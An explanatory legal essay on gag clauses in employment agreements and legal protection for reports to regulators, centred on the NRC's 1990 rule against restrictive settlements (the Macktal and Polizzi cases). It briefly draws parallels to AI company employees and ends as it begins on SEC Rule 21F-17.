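# Gag clauses and protected disclosures to regulators in nuclear and AI employment

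## Secrecy agreements, protected reports and three ways to protect a report

A secrecy agreement is a contract in which an employee promises not to reveal certain information about an employer, often with no end date. Hrdy and Seaman, in *Beyond Trade Secrecy* (2024), cite an estimate that about 57 percent of US employees definitely or probably had one in 2017, and another 8.5 percent did not know. Federal and state laws encourage employees to report wrongdoing to government agencies and protect those who do. The contract and the law conflict when the employer calls the evidence of wrongdoing confidential. A reactor engineer who finds a falsified inspection record faces this conflict, as does an AI researcher who finds that a company misreported a safety test.

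The Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)*, a page of advice for technology workers, says that a contract cannot enforceably stop someone from taking information about a violation of federal law or regulation to the government. It adds that this is open to interpretation and that a lawyer can help. The advice is roughly right, but it covers only violations of law, and "not enforceable" means only that a court would decline to help the employer. The clause remains in the signed contract, and an employee who does not know the law may obey it and stay silent, which lawyers call a chilling effect. American law has no single answer to the separate question of whether the employer did anything wrong by writing the clause.

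### What the contracts contain

A gag clause is any contract term that forbids, restricts or penalises speaking, whatever it is called. The most familiar is the nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal information that the employer treats as confidential. Hrdy and Seaman prefer the name "confidentiality agreement", because almost all the contracts they collected from federal trade-secret lawsuits also prohibited employees from using the information. Few of those contracts had a time limit. One securities trader's agreement defined confidential information so broadly that it covered practically anything usable in trading securities.

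A nondisparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. It can cover true statements that contain no confidential information, so a former employee who calls a company careless about safety may break the promise without revealing any secrets. Some of these clauses also cover conversations with government. According to Above the Law's *The SEC Doesn't Like Your Employment Agreements* (2017), a company was fined $180,000 in December 2016 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices American securities markets. The nondisparagement clause in the company's severance agreement had barred employees from communicating with the SEC and other agencies.

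Other terms let employees report only on certain conditions. Under a consent or notice requirement, an employee must ask the employer's permission, or warn the employer, before speaking to an outsider. This comes close to prohibiting reports about the employer, because it reveals who is reporting and gives the company time to prepare. The SEC's first case about such wording, in April 2015, concerned statements that witnesses in a company's internal investigations had to sign. According to an SEC official in *SEC Matters*, the statements warned that anyone who discussed the interview with outside parties without prior approval could face discipline, including dismissal.

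A waiver of awards weakens an employee's financial motive to report. The SEC pays cash to whistleblowers whose original information leads to a successful case and a monetary recovery. An employee who signs a waiver may still report but gives up the money. Troutman's *The SEC Doesn't Like Your Employment Agreements* describes large penalties against companies whose severance and other agreements restricted cooperation with the SEC, the receipt of awards, or both. Under a forfeiture clause, an employee who speaks loses severance pay, shares or options. OpenAI's exit agreements, which were publicly disputed in 2024, put former employees' vested equity at risk. When equity makes up much of a person's wealth, the threat of losing it is probably a stronger deterrent than the distant prospect of a lawsuit for damages.

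In 2015, the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower organisation, and the firm Zuckerman Law filed a *Petition for Rulemaking* with the Department of Labor. It asked the department to prohibit "de facto gag clauses" in settlement agreements, which discourage reports without openly banning them. The department already reviewed settlements in whistleblower cases for express gag provisions. It enforces more than 20 whistleblower laws across several industries, according to the National Law Review's *Petition Urges DOL to Target Contractual Clauses Discouraging Whistleblowing*.

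Employers can avoid much of this trouble with a savings clause, or carve-out, which exempts reports to government from the agreement's restrictions.

### Trade secrets and merely confidential information

The legal definition of a trade secret is narrower than companies often suggest when they apply the term to everything an NDA covers. Under federal law, as reproduced by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Courts have added that an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience can never be an employer's trade secret.

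An unpublished training method that gives an AI company an edge over its rivals could easily meet these conditions. A memo recording that managers ignored a failed safety test is a harder case. The company may have guarded the memo closely, but its secrecy seems valuable mainly because disclosure would bring embarrassment or an investigation, and a competitor could do little with it. The memo may well still be confidential under the employee's contract, because the contract sets its own definition of confidential information.

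Trade secret law covers less information than an NDA can, but its protection is stronger. It binds people who never signed anything, if they knew or had reason to know that the secret came from someone with a duty to keep it. It gives employers better remedies than contract law does, and an individual who steals a trade secret can face up to ten years in prison. Employers who sue a former employee therefore tend to claim both trade secret theft and breach of contract. If the court finds that the information was not a trade secret, the contract claim may survive, as Hrdy and Seaman explain. Similarly, a law that removes liability for disclosing trade secrets to a regulator does not by itself remove liability for breaking an NDA.

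### Rules about punishment and rules about contracts

A protected disclosure is a report that the law protects because of its subject, its recipient and the reporter's state of mind (typically a reasonable belief that something unlawful has happened). The law can protect it in two different ways.

An anti-retaliation rule forbids an employer to punish an employee for making a report. It applies only after the employee has done something protected and the employer has fired, demoted or otherwise harmed the employee because of it. An anti-gag rule forbids contract terms or acts that hinder a report, and an employer can break it before anyone has reported anything.

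Both kinds appear in a regulation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian nuclear reactors. One paragraph of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection* prohibits discrimination against workers who report nuclear safety violations. A worker who faces such discrimination has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order reinstatement, back pay and compensatory damages. Another paragraph prohibits employment agreements and settlements from containing terms that would discourage such reports, even if nobody has been fired.

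The SEC's 2015 case against KBR, an engineering contractor, illustrates the same point for securities. Holland & Knight's *Overblown?* (2022) points out that the SEC did not allege that KBR had deterred any employee from coming forward. The potential chilling effect of the wording was enough for the SEC to act. KBR settled and agreed to rewrite its form.

### When a court refuses to enforce a promise

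If a company sues an employee for breaking a secrecy agreement, the employee can argue under ordinary contract law that the agreement is unenforceable, even if no special rule applies. Courts do not enforce a promise when doing so would harm the public too much. They usually apply the test in section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under that test, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it.

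The U.S. Supreme Court adopted a test of this kind for federal rights in *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), a case about a promise not to sue. In 1983, police in a New Hampshire town arrested a businessman, Bernard Rumery, for witness tampering. His lawyer and the prosecutor agreed that the prosecutor would drop the charge and Rumery would not sue the town, its officials or the witness. Ten months later, Rumery sued anyway under the federal statute that allows suits over violations of constitutional rights. He argued that public policy made his promise unenforceable.

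The appeals court agreed and held all such bargains invalid. The Supreme Court reversed, five votes to four, and rejected a blanket rule. It held that a promise is unenforceable if, in the circumstances, a public policy that enforcement would harm outweighs the interest in enforcement. Rumery's promise passed this test because he was an experienced businessman, he was not in jail, his own lawyer had drafted the agreement, and he had thought about it for three days. The prosecutor also had a legitimate reason to spare the witness a trial. Justice O'Connor, whose vote made the majority, added that whoever relies on such a promise must prove that it was voluntary and free of abuse. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the emphasis on free choice was misplaced, since nearly every contract that courts refuse to enforce was a rational decision by the people who made it, just as a driver who bribes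 a police officer to avoid a ticket chooses freely.

An employer could cite *Rumery* to argue that an adult with a lawyer may sign away a federal right, but the analogy is weak in one respect. Rumery gave up his own lawsuit, and four of the five justices in the majority stressed that he had no public duty to bring it and that Congress had left the choice to the injured person. A regulator acts for investors, or for people who live near a reactor, so those people have a stake in whether an employee agrees not to report.

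Lower courts have generally favoured reports over secrecy agreements. In *EEOC v. Astra* (1996), which Whistleblower Network News summarises, a federal appeals court refused to enforce a settlement that barred employees from helping the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal job-discrimination agency, investigate harassment. *Don't Fear NDAs*, a guide by the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, lists a similar ruling from 1987. The question was still open for reports to the SEC when Moberly, Thomas and Zuckerman predicted in *De Facto Gag Clauses* (2014) that courts would refuse to enforce agreements that prevent cooperation with the SEC or materially weaken the incentive of an award.

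Three years later a court did part of what they had predicted. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, BofI, had signed a promise not to disclose its trade secrets or confidential information in any manner. He took information and documents to federal agencies. After he sued the bank for retaliation, the bank sued him for breach of contract. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California gave real weight to freedom of contract, the protection of trade secrets, the privacy of customers and the bank's interest in other confidential business information. It weighed these against the whistleblower statutes. Most of those statutes are anti-retaliation rules that do not mention contracts, but the court treated them as evidence of public policy. It also noted that enforcing the agreement against reports to the SEC would violate the SEC's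 rule.

The result depended on what Erhart had done with the information. The agreement was unenforceable as to his communications with the SEC and the bank's main regulator. For the files he had copied, he would have to show at trial that taking them was reasonably necessary to support his allegations. The statutes he relied on did not protect disclosures to the press, although the bank had not proved that he leaked anything. That lack of protection is hard to reconcile with the Tech Worker Handbook's broader claim that NDAs do not bind where information is "manifestly in the public interest".

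*Erhart* also shows that an employee reading an NDA cannot confidently predict how a court would apply the balancing test. The employee raises public policy as a defence after the employer has sued, and has the burden of proving it. California courts say they will strike down a contract on this ground only when the case is "free from doubt".

### Forbid the clause, forbid the act, or immunise the disclosure

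Legislators and agencies have used three techniques to try to give a firmer answer in advance. To see their effects, suppose a contract prohibits an employee from disclosing confidential information to any third party without the company's written consent and has no savings clause.

An NRC regulation forbids any provision in an employment agreement that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected activity. The sample clause violates this rule because it restricts a report about reactor safety. The wording alone is a violation, so the NRC can impose a civil penalty or act against the company's licence without showing that the company ever threatened anyone.

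SEC Rule 21F-17, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits any action that impedes a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce the sample clause against such a report would clearly breach the rule. The rule's text addresses conduct, and an unenforced clause is not obviously conduct, but the SEC treated KBR's use of restrictive wording as a violation. That brings the SEC's approach close to the NRC's in practice. KBR settled, so no judge ruled on the SEC's reading in that case.

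Congress took another route in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which grants immunity for the disclosure. The sample clause stays in the contract, and the company commits no offence by writing it. But someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, has no criminal or civil liability under federal or state trade secret law. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, explains in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) that Congress wanted an immunity and not merely a defence because the cost of defending a lawsuit, even successfully, would keep people from coming forward. The immunity's text refers to trade secret law but does not mention breach of contract.

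The National Whistleblower Center points to two other protections. A 2016 appropriations act withheld federal money from contractors whose confidentiality agreements restrict lawful reports of fraud, waste or abuse, and a 2012 statute requires a savings statement in the government's own nondisclosure agreements.

Three questions help to place any rule of this kind.

- Which subjects does it cover? The NRC's rule concerns nuclear safety and other matters within the agency's responsibilities, the SEC's concerns possible securities violations, and the trade-secret immunity extends to suspected violations of any law. A danger that breaks no law may fall outside the last two.
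- Which recipients does it cover? A report to the SEC's staff, to a state official, to the employee's own lawyer and to a newspaper can have four different legal outcomes, even if the words are identical.
- What happens to the clause? An agency may be able to punish the company for having written it. A court may refuse to enforce it once the company sues. Or the clause may remain valid, with an immunity that covers some disclosures and leaves the employee liable for others.

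## The NRC rule on employment agreements

The oldest of the three rules grew out of a settlement with an electrician. Joseph Macktal started work in January 1985 for Brown & Root, the contractor building the Comanche Peak nuclear power plant near Glen Rose, Texas. According to *Shackling the Secretary's Hands* (Dade, 1992), he raised technical safety concerns with the company's in-house investigators over four months in 1985 and 1986. On 2 January 1986 Brown & Root gave him a written warning for missing too much work in December. The next day he wrote to his supervisor that he believed the company was harassing him for identifying safety problems, and asked to be relieved of his duties until the authorities could resolve the matter. Brown & Root took this as a resignation and escorted him off the site.

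A month later Macktal complained to the Department of Labor under section 210 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which forbids nuclear employers to retaliate against workers who report safety problems. Congress later renumbered it section 211 and extended the deadline for complaints from 30 days to 180. The two sides settled in January 1987. Brown & Root paid $15,000 to Macktal and $20,000 to his lawyers, according to The Post-Standard's *NRC Did Not Object to Contractor Buying Whistle-Blower's Silence* (1989).

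In return, Macktal promised not to appear voluntarily as a witness or a party before the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, the NRC panel hearing the case for Comanche Peak's operating licence. If he received a subpoena, he had to tell Brown & Root immediately and take all reasonable steps to avoid testifying. *Completed OI Investigation Regarding Alleged Improprieties by Brown & Root* (Taylor, 1990) summarised these terms for the NRC's commissioners. The promise, in paragraph 3 of the settlement, restricted his part in the licensing case and did not concern trade secrets.

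### The NRC changes its mind

The settlement stayed confidential for more than a year. When the Secretary of Labor asked to see it, Brown & Root and Macktal's original lawyers refused. In June 1988, the plant's owner, Texas Utilities Electric (TU Electric), agreed with a citizens' group to try in good faith to settle whistleblower claims for a total of up to $5.5 million. Soon after that deal became public, Macktal told newspaper reporters that he had signed his settlement under coercion and that he had further safety concerns about Comanche Peak that he had never raised with the regulators. A second citizens' group, which was trying to join the licensing case late, filed an affidavit from him with the NRC.

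In December 1988 the commissioners considered Macktal's settlement and saw no violation of federal law or NRC regulations. A law firm that later opposed the NRC's rule quoted their reasoning in the docket of the NRC's *Preserving the Free Flow of Information to the Commission* (1989). The commissioners read the agreement as letting Macktal take any safety concern directly to the NRC and answer a subpoena unless the issuing officer quashed it. In their reading, he gave up only voluntary appearances in certain proceedings on behalf of certain named people and groups. They accepted this so long as he could still reach the NRC "in a reasonably convenient manner".

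Under this reasoning, a safety report is complete once the NRC's staff have the information. But in a licensing hearing, opponents of the plant can put evidence before a board that must rule on it. Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, one of the few groups to support the later rule, made this argument to the NRC. The group wrote that if only a whistleblower knows the facts behind an objection, the objection will fail without that person's help, and the objectors will lose a hearing to which the law entitles them.

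The NRC retreated in two steps in April 1989. On 20 April the commissioners withdrew their comment on Macktal's agreement because the Department of Labor was still considering it, but they did not find the agreement unlawful. The NRC changed its position a week later, when it wrote to nuclear plant operators and their main contractors that such clauses were unacceptable. It told them to look for others in their past agreements, tell anyone bound by one to disregard it, and report what they found by the end of July.

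On 3 May the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, wrote to the Secretary of Labor, Elizabeth Dole, that settlements which impede communication with the NRC were clearly contrary to the aims of the Energy Reorganization Act. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993) quotes the letter. A Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on the agreements for the next day. The subcommittee had already documented that Gibbs & Hill, another Comanche Peak contractor, had paid an employee $30,000, and its staff knew of a similar offer at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The Senate's interest probably hastened the NRC's change of mind, though an NRC spokesman would say only that the commission had "backed off a little".

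### A proposal that almost nobody liked

The NRC published a proposed rule on 18 July 1989. It would have required every licensee (a company that holds an NRC licence) to ensure that neither it nor its contractors put a gag clause in any agreement affecting employment. Licensees would have had sixty days to set up procedures to ensure this. They would have had to tell their contractors about the ban, make sure they learned of every related retaliation complaint against a contractor, and review contractors' settlements of such complaints in advance.

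The NRC counted 43 comments on the rule. Thirty-six opposed it and seven supported it with changes, though nearly all endorsed its aim.

Most of the anger was about the duty to police contractors. General Electric complained that a licensee would have to treat the local car repairman as if he were running a nuclear operation. Cleveland Electric, which ran the Perry plant in Ohio, asked whether a utility that bought a light bulb from General Electric would have to vouch for General Electric's employment contracts. The industry's trade body, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), reported that one utility had more than 10,500 open contracts related to its nuclear work, not counting subcontractors. The NRC had estimated the burden at eight hours a year for each reactor licensee.

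Opponents also objected that the NRC was basing a rule on one case. Replies to the April letter undercut this objection. In the final rule, the NRC reported that licensees had initially identified more than a dozen agreements with restrictive or questionable wording, and in a letter to the Senate it gave the number as 18. After reading that letter, Colvin (1989), writing for NUMARC, formally withdrew the trade body's objection. The agreements remained confidential, so outsiders could not judge how restrictive they were.

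Billie Garde, a lawyer for whistleblowers, made a more searching criticism. She had represented Macktal when he settled, and he was by then suing her. She agreed that no settlement should keep safety concerns from the NRC, but she feared that the rule would hurt the people it was meant to help. Employers often settle retaliation cases to end the conflict, she argued, and if a settlement could no longer do that, they might prefer to litigate until the worker was exhausted. She thought this danger was serious because she believed the NRC itself did almost nothing about retaliation. She listed workers who had reported harassment to the NRC and then waited years while it left the matter to the Department of Labor.

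Garde's argument shows that an anti-gag rule stops workers from selling their silence. A worker is better off overall only if the law against retaliation is strong enough to make up for the lost payment. The argument does not justify gag clauses, and Garde did not use it that way.

Commissioner Thomas Roberts opposed the rule from the start. In separate views published with the proposal, he wrote that an agreement was lawful as long as it left a whistleblower some way to bring safety information to the NRC. He saw no safety reason to stop employees from bargaining away even one avenue of access, and he expected the rule to cause more litigation and interfere needlessly in private contracts. All the commissioners had taken essentially the same position in December 1988.

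### What changed in the final rule

On the day the NRC published its proposal, the Secretary of Labor decided *Polizzi v. Gibbs & Hill*. Lorenzo Mario Polizzi had settled a retaliation complaint and promised not to testify voluntarily in NRC proceedings about the plant where he had worked. The agreement expressly let him take all his safety concerns to the NRC in other ways, but the Secretary held the restriction unenforceable because it was against public policy. She also confirmed that the department's judges must review every settlement of a nuclear retaliation complaint before dismissing the case.

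*Polizzi* allowed the NRC to drop the most unpopular parts of its proposal, which would have required licensees to review settlements in advance and track complaints against contractors. These steps were unnecessary because the Department of Labor would scrutinise the settlements anyway. The final rule prohibits the clauses and requires licensees to tell their contractors about the prohibition. Licensees can choose how to prevent violations, but they remain responsible for those their contractors commit in licensed work, even if they did not know about them.

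Industry groups wanted to confine the rule to settlements of section 210 complaints. The NRC refused because the questionable agreements that licensees had found included settlements of ordinary lawsuits in state and federal courts. It also expanded the final rule to cover all conduct that its anti-retaliation rule already protected, including testimony. The proposal had covered only voluntary reports to the NRC about possible violations.

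The NRC had asked whether some limits on testimony should be allowed if an employee had another way to reach the agency. Five commenters favoured allowing some limits and four opposed any. The NRC chose a total ban, partly because lawyers could invent so many kinds of restriction that guidance separating good ones from bad ones would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to write.

The NRC had also asked whether every employment agreement should contain a savings clause. Comments split four to four. The operator of a plant in Washington State wanted prescribed wording, so that companies using it could be sure they complied. The NRC declined. Licensees already had to post a notice telling workers of their right to come to the NRC, and *Polizzi* had shown that a savings clause does not necessarily make a restrictive clause lawful. Polizzi's agreement kept one route to the NRC open but closed another.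 A savings clause that covered every protected route would avoid this problem, because no restriction on those routes would remain.

The commissioners approved the rule four to one on 15 February 1990. Roberts told the meeting that he did not want anyone to think he wished to keep safety information from the commission, according to the transcript in the NRC's *Affirmation/Discussion and Vote* (1990). The rule took effect on 20 April.

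Commissioner James Curtiss voted for the rule reluctantly and explained why in a published comment. If the NRC could not tolerate any restriction on its sources of safety information, he saw no reason to limit the rule to agreements between employers and employees. A settlement between two companies, or between a company and a protester, could keep the same facts from the NRC, but the rule did not cover those settlements.

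### The argument about proprietary information

Some companies objected that employees might take commercial secrets to the regulator, an objection AI companies could make today. Westinghouse, which supplied reactors and fuel, warned that the proposal threatened the basis of its proprietary information agreements. Some such agreements required employees to follow set procedures to keep information confidential, and Westinghouse thought the rule might cancel them. It asked for procedures that would require the NRC to keep safety information confidential until the NRC either returned it or gave the owner a chance to argue for permanent protection. NUMARC made a similar request. Cleveland Electric asked whether an ordinary duty to protect trade secrets might count as discouraging a report. General Electric complained about the rule's scope but did not raise the issue of commercial secrets.

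The NRC already had regulations for protecting the proprietary information it received, and it saw little merit in making employees follow a company's procedures before they came forward. It thought such a requirement would probably inhibit them. It wrote that employers should at most require employees to tell the NRC that the information may be proprietary, so that its staff can handle it properly.

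Under this answer, an employer can ask for a label on the documents, but it cannot ask the employee to get consent first or go through an internal clearance process that alerts managers. The NRC takes over the duty to protect the secret, and the employer gives up control over whether the NRC sees it. The NRC gave this answer in its explanation of the rule, and the rule's text does not mention proprietary information. A court would therefore treat the answer as the agency's reading of its own regulation, which carries less weight than an express provision.

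In her comments, Garde described a case from before 1990 in which a major contractor threatened to sue an employee for breaching an alleged proprietary agreement. The employee kept his safety concerns to himself for years, until the Government Accountability Project negotiated a deal that let him pursue them. Garde pointed out that the proposed rule would not prevent lawsuits over information that a company had labelled proprietary to keep it quiet. The final rule does not expressly prevent them either. It forbids gag clauses, but unlike the later trade-secret immunity, it does not state that a person who discloses a secret is immune from liability.

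### What the rule forbids, phrase by phrase

For reactors, the rule is one long sentence in the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR 50.7(f).

The rule applies to any agreement "affecting the compensation, terms, conditions and privileges of employment". This covers employment contracts, severance agreements and settlements of all kinds of employment disputes. Its text refers to "an employee", but the NRC's summary of the rule also refers to former employees, and Macktal and Polizzi had both signed their agreements to end disputes with their employers.

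No such agreement may "contain any provision" of the forbidden kind, which is why the wording alone breaks the rule.

The rule forbids provisions that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" protected activity. A ban on contacting the NRC prohibits such activity, and Macktal's promise to resist subpoenas restricts it. "Otherwise discourage" also covers terms that leave employees free to speak but penalise them for it, such as by taking away severance pay. Cleveland Electric objected that, read literally, these two words would outlaw every settlement, because an employee who has received money and dropped a claim has less reason to complain to the NRC. That reading seems too literal. The rule concerns provisions of an agreement, and a payment for ending a lawsuit does not penalise the employee for speaking afterwards unless the employee must then return it.

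The law firm Conner & Wetterhahn asked about a harder case, in which an employee accepts a lump sum instead of getting the job back. Someone who has left the plant will see fewer safety problems and so report fewer. The NRC probably did not mean to forbid such settlements, which are common in employment disputes, but the rule's wording could make that clearer.

"Protected activity" has the same meaning as in the NRC's anti-retaliation rule. It includes giving the NRC information about possible violations, asking it to take action against an employer, and testifying in its proceedings or helping with them. The current text also mentions reports to the employee's own employer, which the 1990 version of paragraph (f) did not. A clause that penalised an engineer for complaining to a manager about a reactor's safety would therefore also violate the rule.

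The rule covers disclosures about "potential violations or other matters within NRC's regulatory responsibilities", so a worker does not have to allege that anyone broke the law. A problem with plant security can qualify, and so can a hazard that no regulation yet addresses, if the hazard falls within the NRC's responsibilities. This breadth matters because people in a technical field often notice a danger before anyone has written a standard for it.

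The NRC did not include protection for reports to journalists or the general public in the rule. One commenter asked it to ban restrictions on communications with anyone, and the NRC declined. Northeast Utilities asked for the opposite, an express statement that settlements may keep employees from talking to the media, but the NRC did not add that to the text either.

If a licensee, an applicant for a licence, or any of their contractors or subcontractors breaches the rule, the NRC can impose a civil penalty, take other enforcement action, or deny, suspend or revoke the licence. When it proposed the rule, the NRC warned that it would act against violators without waiting for the Department of Labor to finish with the same dispute. Paragraph (f) provides no compensation for the employee, who can get it only for retaliation, through the Department of Labor.

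The same prohibition appears in the NRC's regulations for other licensed activities. The U.S. Department of Labor lists sections 30.7(g), 40.7(g), 60.9(f), 61.9(f), 70.7(g) and 72.10(f), which cover, among other things, radioactive materials used in hospitals, nuclear fuel materials, waste disposal and the storage of spent fuel. A May 2025 executive order directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within eighteen months, so anyone relying on the exact wording should check the current Code.

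### Forbidden, but not declared void

Paragraph (f) provides that no agreement "may contain" the prohibited clauses and makes a breach grounds for punishment, but it does not cancel a clause that a company includes anyway or state what happens to it.

The idea that such clauses have no legal force came from the Department of Labor. In *Polizzi*, the Secretary relied on public policy, the doctrine that lets a court refuse to enforce a harmful promise. She did not hold that the clause violated section 210, which does not mention contracts. The National Whistleblower Center (1992) notes that she drew on *EEOC v. Cosmair* (1987), in which a federal appeals court held that employees cannot waive their right to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

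In its final rule, the NRC wrote that the amendment enabled it to take enforcement action over agreements that had "already been declared to be against public policy". It also explained that unenforceability alone was not enough, because employers and employees would have had to guess which clauses a judge might later reject. The agreements that licensees had just found suggested that they had guessed wrong or had not considered the question.

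The two kinds of protection support each other. If a company sued an engineer for breaking a clause that paragraph (f) forbids, the engineer's lawyer would argue that the clause violates public policy and cite the regulation as strong evidence. The engineer would very probably win, but would still have to defend the lawsuit. The threat of a penalty gives the company a reason to leave the clause out of the agreement.

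### Can one clause be struck out and the rest kept?

In *Polizzi*, the Secretary struck an unlawful gag clause from a settlement and approved the rest. In November 1989, she also removed paragraph 3, the gag clause, from Macktal's settlement, enforced the remaining terms and dismissed his retaliation complaint.

Macktal had instead asked her to disapprove the whole agreement so that he could pursue his case. He appealed, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals agreed with him on this point, but it also held that he had validly consented to the settlement and could not withdraw his consent.

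As Dade explains, the court based its decision on the wording of the statute, which requires the Secretary to grant relief, deny the complaint, or end the case through a settlement that she "entered into". The court took this to mean a settlement to which the employee, the employer and the Secretary all consent. She could approve the agreement as written, reject it, or persuade the other two to change it, but she could not delete a term and impose the rest on them. The court compared her to a federal judge in a class action, who, under Supreme Court precedent, could accept or refuse a proposed settlement but not rewrite it.

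The Secretary had argued that paragraph 3 was not an essential part of the bargain, the test in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* for enforcing the rest of an agreement. The court thought it did not need to decide that. Paragraph 3 was at least important enough that neither side could have added or removed it without the other's consent, which made it a material term.

The case then went back to a new Secretary, Robert Reich. Brown & Root urged him to approve the settlement, arguing that paragraph 3 no longer mattered. The company said that Macktal had already told the agencies everything he knew, that the NRC had announced that such clauses would not be enforced, and that Brown & Root had waived its right to enforce this one against reports to the NRC. Macktal had also kept the $35,000.

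In October 1993 Reich rejected the whole settlement and sent the complaint back for further proceedings. He wrote that the company's assurance that paragraph 3 was unenforceable was only a prediction of what a court might do. He also found it unclear whether Brown & Root's waiver covered agencies other than the NRC, or whether it bound the other companies that the settlement protected. His more fundamental concern was that people who had never heard of the case might see such a clause in an approved settlement and conclude that it was legitimate, since they could not be expected to know the subtleties that made it harmless.

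Reich's approach gives employers a stronger reason to leave out gag clauses, because including one can cost them the entire settlement. If the department merely deletes the clause, an employer risks little by trying one, since at worst it gets the settlement it would otherwise have had. The disadvantage of Reich's approach is that a worker who is happy with the money may lose the deal because of a term the employer insisted on.

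The Fifth Circuit's ruling concerns only the Secretary's power over settlements of retaliation complaints. Most employment contracts never reach the Secretary, and a court hearing an ordinary contract dispute can still refuse to enforce one clause while upholding the rest. An engineer whose contract contains a forbidden clause does not lose its salary provisions.

The NRC's opposition to gag clauses did not make the Secretary of Labor's review of settlements unnecessary. In *Bittner v. Fuel Economy Contracting*, decided in December 1989, before the NRC adopted its rule, an employer argued that an earlier NRC directive against such clauses had left no public interest for the Secretary to protect. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* summarizes the Secretary's reasons for disagreeing. The department also needed information for its own investigations,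 and other settlement terms could affect the public, such as the amount of money, the removal of bad references from personnel files, or a ban on applying for work again. The Secretary also reasoned that if whistleblowers settled on poor terms, their colleagues might decide not to report anything.

### What Macktal had to tell the NRC

Macktal had said publicly that the settlement kept him from reporting further dangers at Comanche Peak, so the NRC tried to find out what they were. His new lawyers would agree to an interview only in Washington, with 30 days' notice and a grant of confidentiality. He did not appear in response to a subpoena in June 1989 or an NRC order in July. A federal court finally ordered him to testify, and the NRC interviewed him on 18 September.

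Taylor, the NRC's executive director for operations, reported in May 1990 that Macktal had raised no new safety issues. Macktal had either elaborated on his earlier allegations or repeated those of others, and the NRC's technical staff already knew about all of them. Investigators also looked into Macktal's claim that Brown & Root's president had met him in a motel and later offered to settle if he would forget about Comanche Peak and move to Arizona. They found that Macktal had initiated the contact, and they found no evidence of illegal conduct in the company's dealings with him.

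According to the NRC, Macktal's settlement had not kept any hazard from the agency's staff, which weakens his case as an example of a danger hidden by a gag clause. Commissioner Roberts could reasonably have said that he had expected this, since the agreement had left other routes to the NRC open.

This finding has limits. The NRC could establish that nothing was missing only by questioning Macktal, more than two and a half years after he signed and with the help of a federal judge. While the settlement was secret, nobody at the NRC could have known whether it concealed something serious. His case also does not show what the people bound by the other agreements knew. Paragraph 3 restricted the evidence that reached the licensing board, and the board had not necessarily heard the evidence for a safety concern just because the staff knew about it.

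That the clause was not illegal is also weaker evidence than it seems, because neither the NRC nor the Secretary of Labor had yet declared such clauses improper when Brown & Root settled with Macktal. Reich noted this when he refused to impose sanctions on the company.

### Secrecy between companies

A case at Comanche Peak soon tested the limit that Curtiss had noticed. Tex-La, a minority owner of the plant, had been in litigation with TU Electric, and the two companies settled in March 1989. In October 1992 the National Whistleblower Center wrote to the NRC, asking it to treat the settlement as a violation of paragraph (f).

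According to the Center, Tex-La had promised that neither it nor its employees, lawyers or consultants would oppose the plant, directly or indirectly, before any court or agency. Tex-La also had to do whatever was needed to stop its consultants and lawyers from helping anyone else oppose the plant. The consultants and lawyers had spent years gathering evidence for the lawsuit. Another minority owner had told the licensing board in 1987 that it had information about misrepresentations by TU Electric on matters such as construction quality and contractors' competence. When an opponent of the plant asked Tex-La for help in 1992, Tex-La's lead lawyer replied that the settlement prevented everyone connected with the company from cooperating.

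TU Electric answered that paragraph (f) did not apply. It argued that the agreement did not affect the terms or conditions of anyone's employment or stop anyone from engaging in protected activity, and that the rule did not cover restrictions on talking to third parties.

The Center had a good reply to the last argument. The Energy Reorganization Act protects people who "assist" in NRC proceedings, and the Department of Labor held in 1987 that a nuclear worker's contacts with a citizens' group were protected. An agreement that stops employees from helping such a group with a licensing case therefore seems to restrict protected activity. TU Electric's argument about employment is stronger. Paragraph (f) covers agreements that affect employment, and a settlement between two owners of a power plant is not obviously one of them, even if complying would require Tex-La to give its staff instructions.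 Tex-La had also signed the settlement a year before the rule took effect.

Whichever reading is right, the dispute shows how a company could try to get around a rule about employment agreements by putting the restriction into a contract with another company and leaving that company to control its own people. Garde had complained in 1989 that the NRC condemned secrecy in settlements with individual workers but tolerated total secrecy in a lawsuit between a Texas utility and Brown & Root over matters central to public safety. A rule meant only to protect the regulator's sources of information would have to cover both kinds of secrecy.

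## SEC Rule 21F-17 and the meaning of impeding a report

A settlement between two companies, like Tex-La's, could break SEC Rule 21F-17(a) if it kept people from reporting a securities violation. The rule applies to any "person", which in securities law includes companies, and does not mention employment. It protects any individual who wants to talk to the SEC's staff. The SEC (2011) adopted it as the last of seventeen whistleblower rules, which took effect on 12 August 2011 and carry out part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The act created the SEC's cash awards for whistleblowers and banned retaliation against them, but it does not expressly ban gag clauses, a point that critics of the rule have stressed.

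### The text of the rule

Paragraph (a) forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. The text gives enforcing a confidentiality agreement against such communication, or threatening to do so, as examples.

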